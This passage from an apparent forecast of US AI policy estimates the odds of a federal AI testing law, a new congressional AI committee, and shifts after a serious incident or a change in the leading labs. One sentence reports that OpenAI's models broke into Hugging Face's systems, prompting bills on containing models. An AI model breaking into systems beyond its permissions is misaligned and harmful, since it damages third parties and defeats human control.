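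Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, instead says Congress won't act because technology companies fund the politicians who would regulate them. Removing developers from the calculation raises the forecast only from 52 to 53. But the calculation can't rule out that the companies' influence keeps the president at 25.

A testing law has a 20% chance because there are ways around the stalemate. Democrats could accept preemption in exchange for testing, or attach testing to next year's defence bill, as supporters of chip controls did with their proposal this year. Trump could also change position.

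The choice of Senate leader matters less. By 23 November, 16 senators supported Schumer and six supported Van Hollen, with most undecided, according to Giella. Schumer's office also promises comprehensive AI legislation. If Van Hollen cared more about testing than Schumer (a salience of 80 rather than 60), the forecast would rise by about one point.

### A new committee

Democrats may create a committee before they pass a law. Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee on AI, as Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had done in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin want a joint House-Senate committee, which Slotkin would model on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, formed in 1946.

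Congress can set up either kind of committee by resolution, without the president's signature. But Republicans can slow the resolution down in the Senate, and the chairs of existing committees have a reason to protect their power over AI bills. There is perhaps a 60% chance that neither committee will exist on 30 June 2027. A committee would probably lead senators to give AI more attention, but it wouldn't remove any veto.

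### Two shocks that would redraw the map

**A serious AI incident** would mainly change positions on testing and blocking. A reasonable threshold for "serious" is California's definition of catastrophic risk, which Brookings gives as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Smaller incidents have changed drafts without producing laws. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee vote on it in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill is still in committee.

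An incident above the threshold could move Senate Republicans from 40 to about 55 on testing and the president from 25 to about 45. A law scoring up to 55 could then pass, and the chance of a testing law in 2027 would rise from 20% to perhaps 45%. The White House might also move its stated position on blocking releases closer to 35, the score for its conduct. If the model involved had open weights, OpenAI and Google would be the most likely to accept limits on open weights, since neither depends on giving its best models away, while Meta would probably move least.

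**A change in which labs lead** would affect the developers' positions more than the politicians'. Amodei wants democracies to pace AI development while chip controls and better security "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing". That plan would be undermined if a Chinese lab caught up. Anthropic would probably keep its score of 85 on chips but ask for less on pacing, and the White House's score of 25 on testing would be more likely to fall than rise. Chip controls could become looser or tighter, since Nvidia could argue that they had failed, while their supporters in Congress would want to strengthen them.

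If Meta took the lead, its score of 5 on open weights might not last, because selling its best model would become more valuable. A Google lead would be hardest to account for, because Google would become one of the most important companies in any negotiation over testing, but the map has no position for it on testing, blocking releases or chips.
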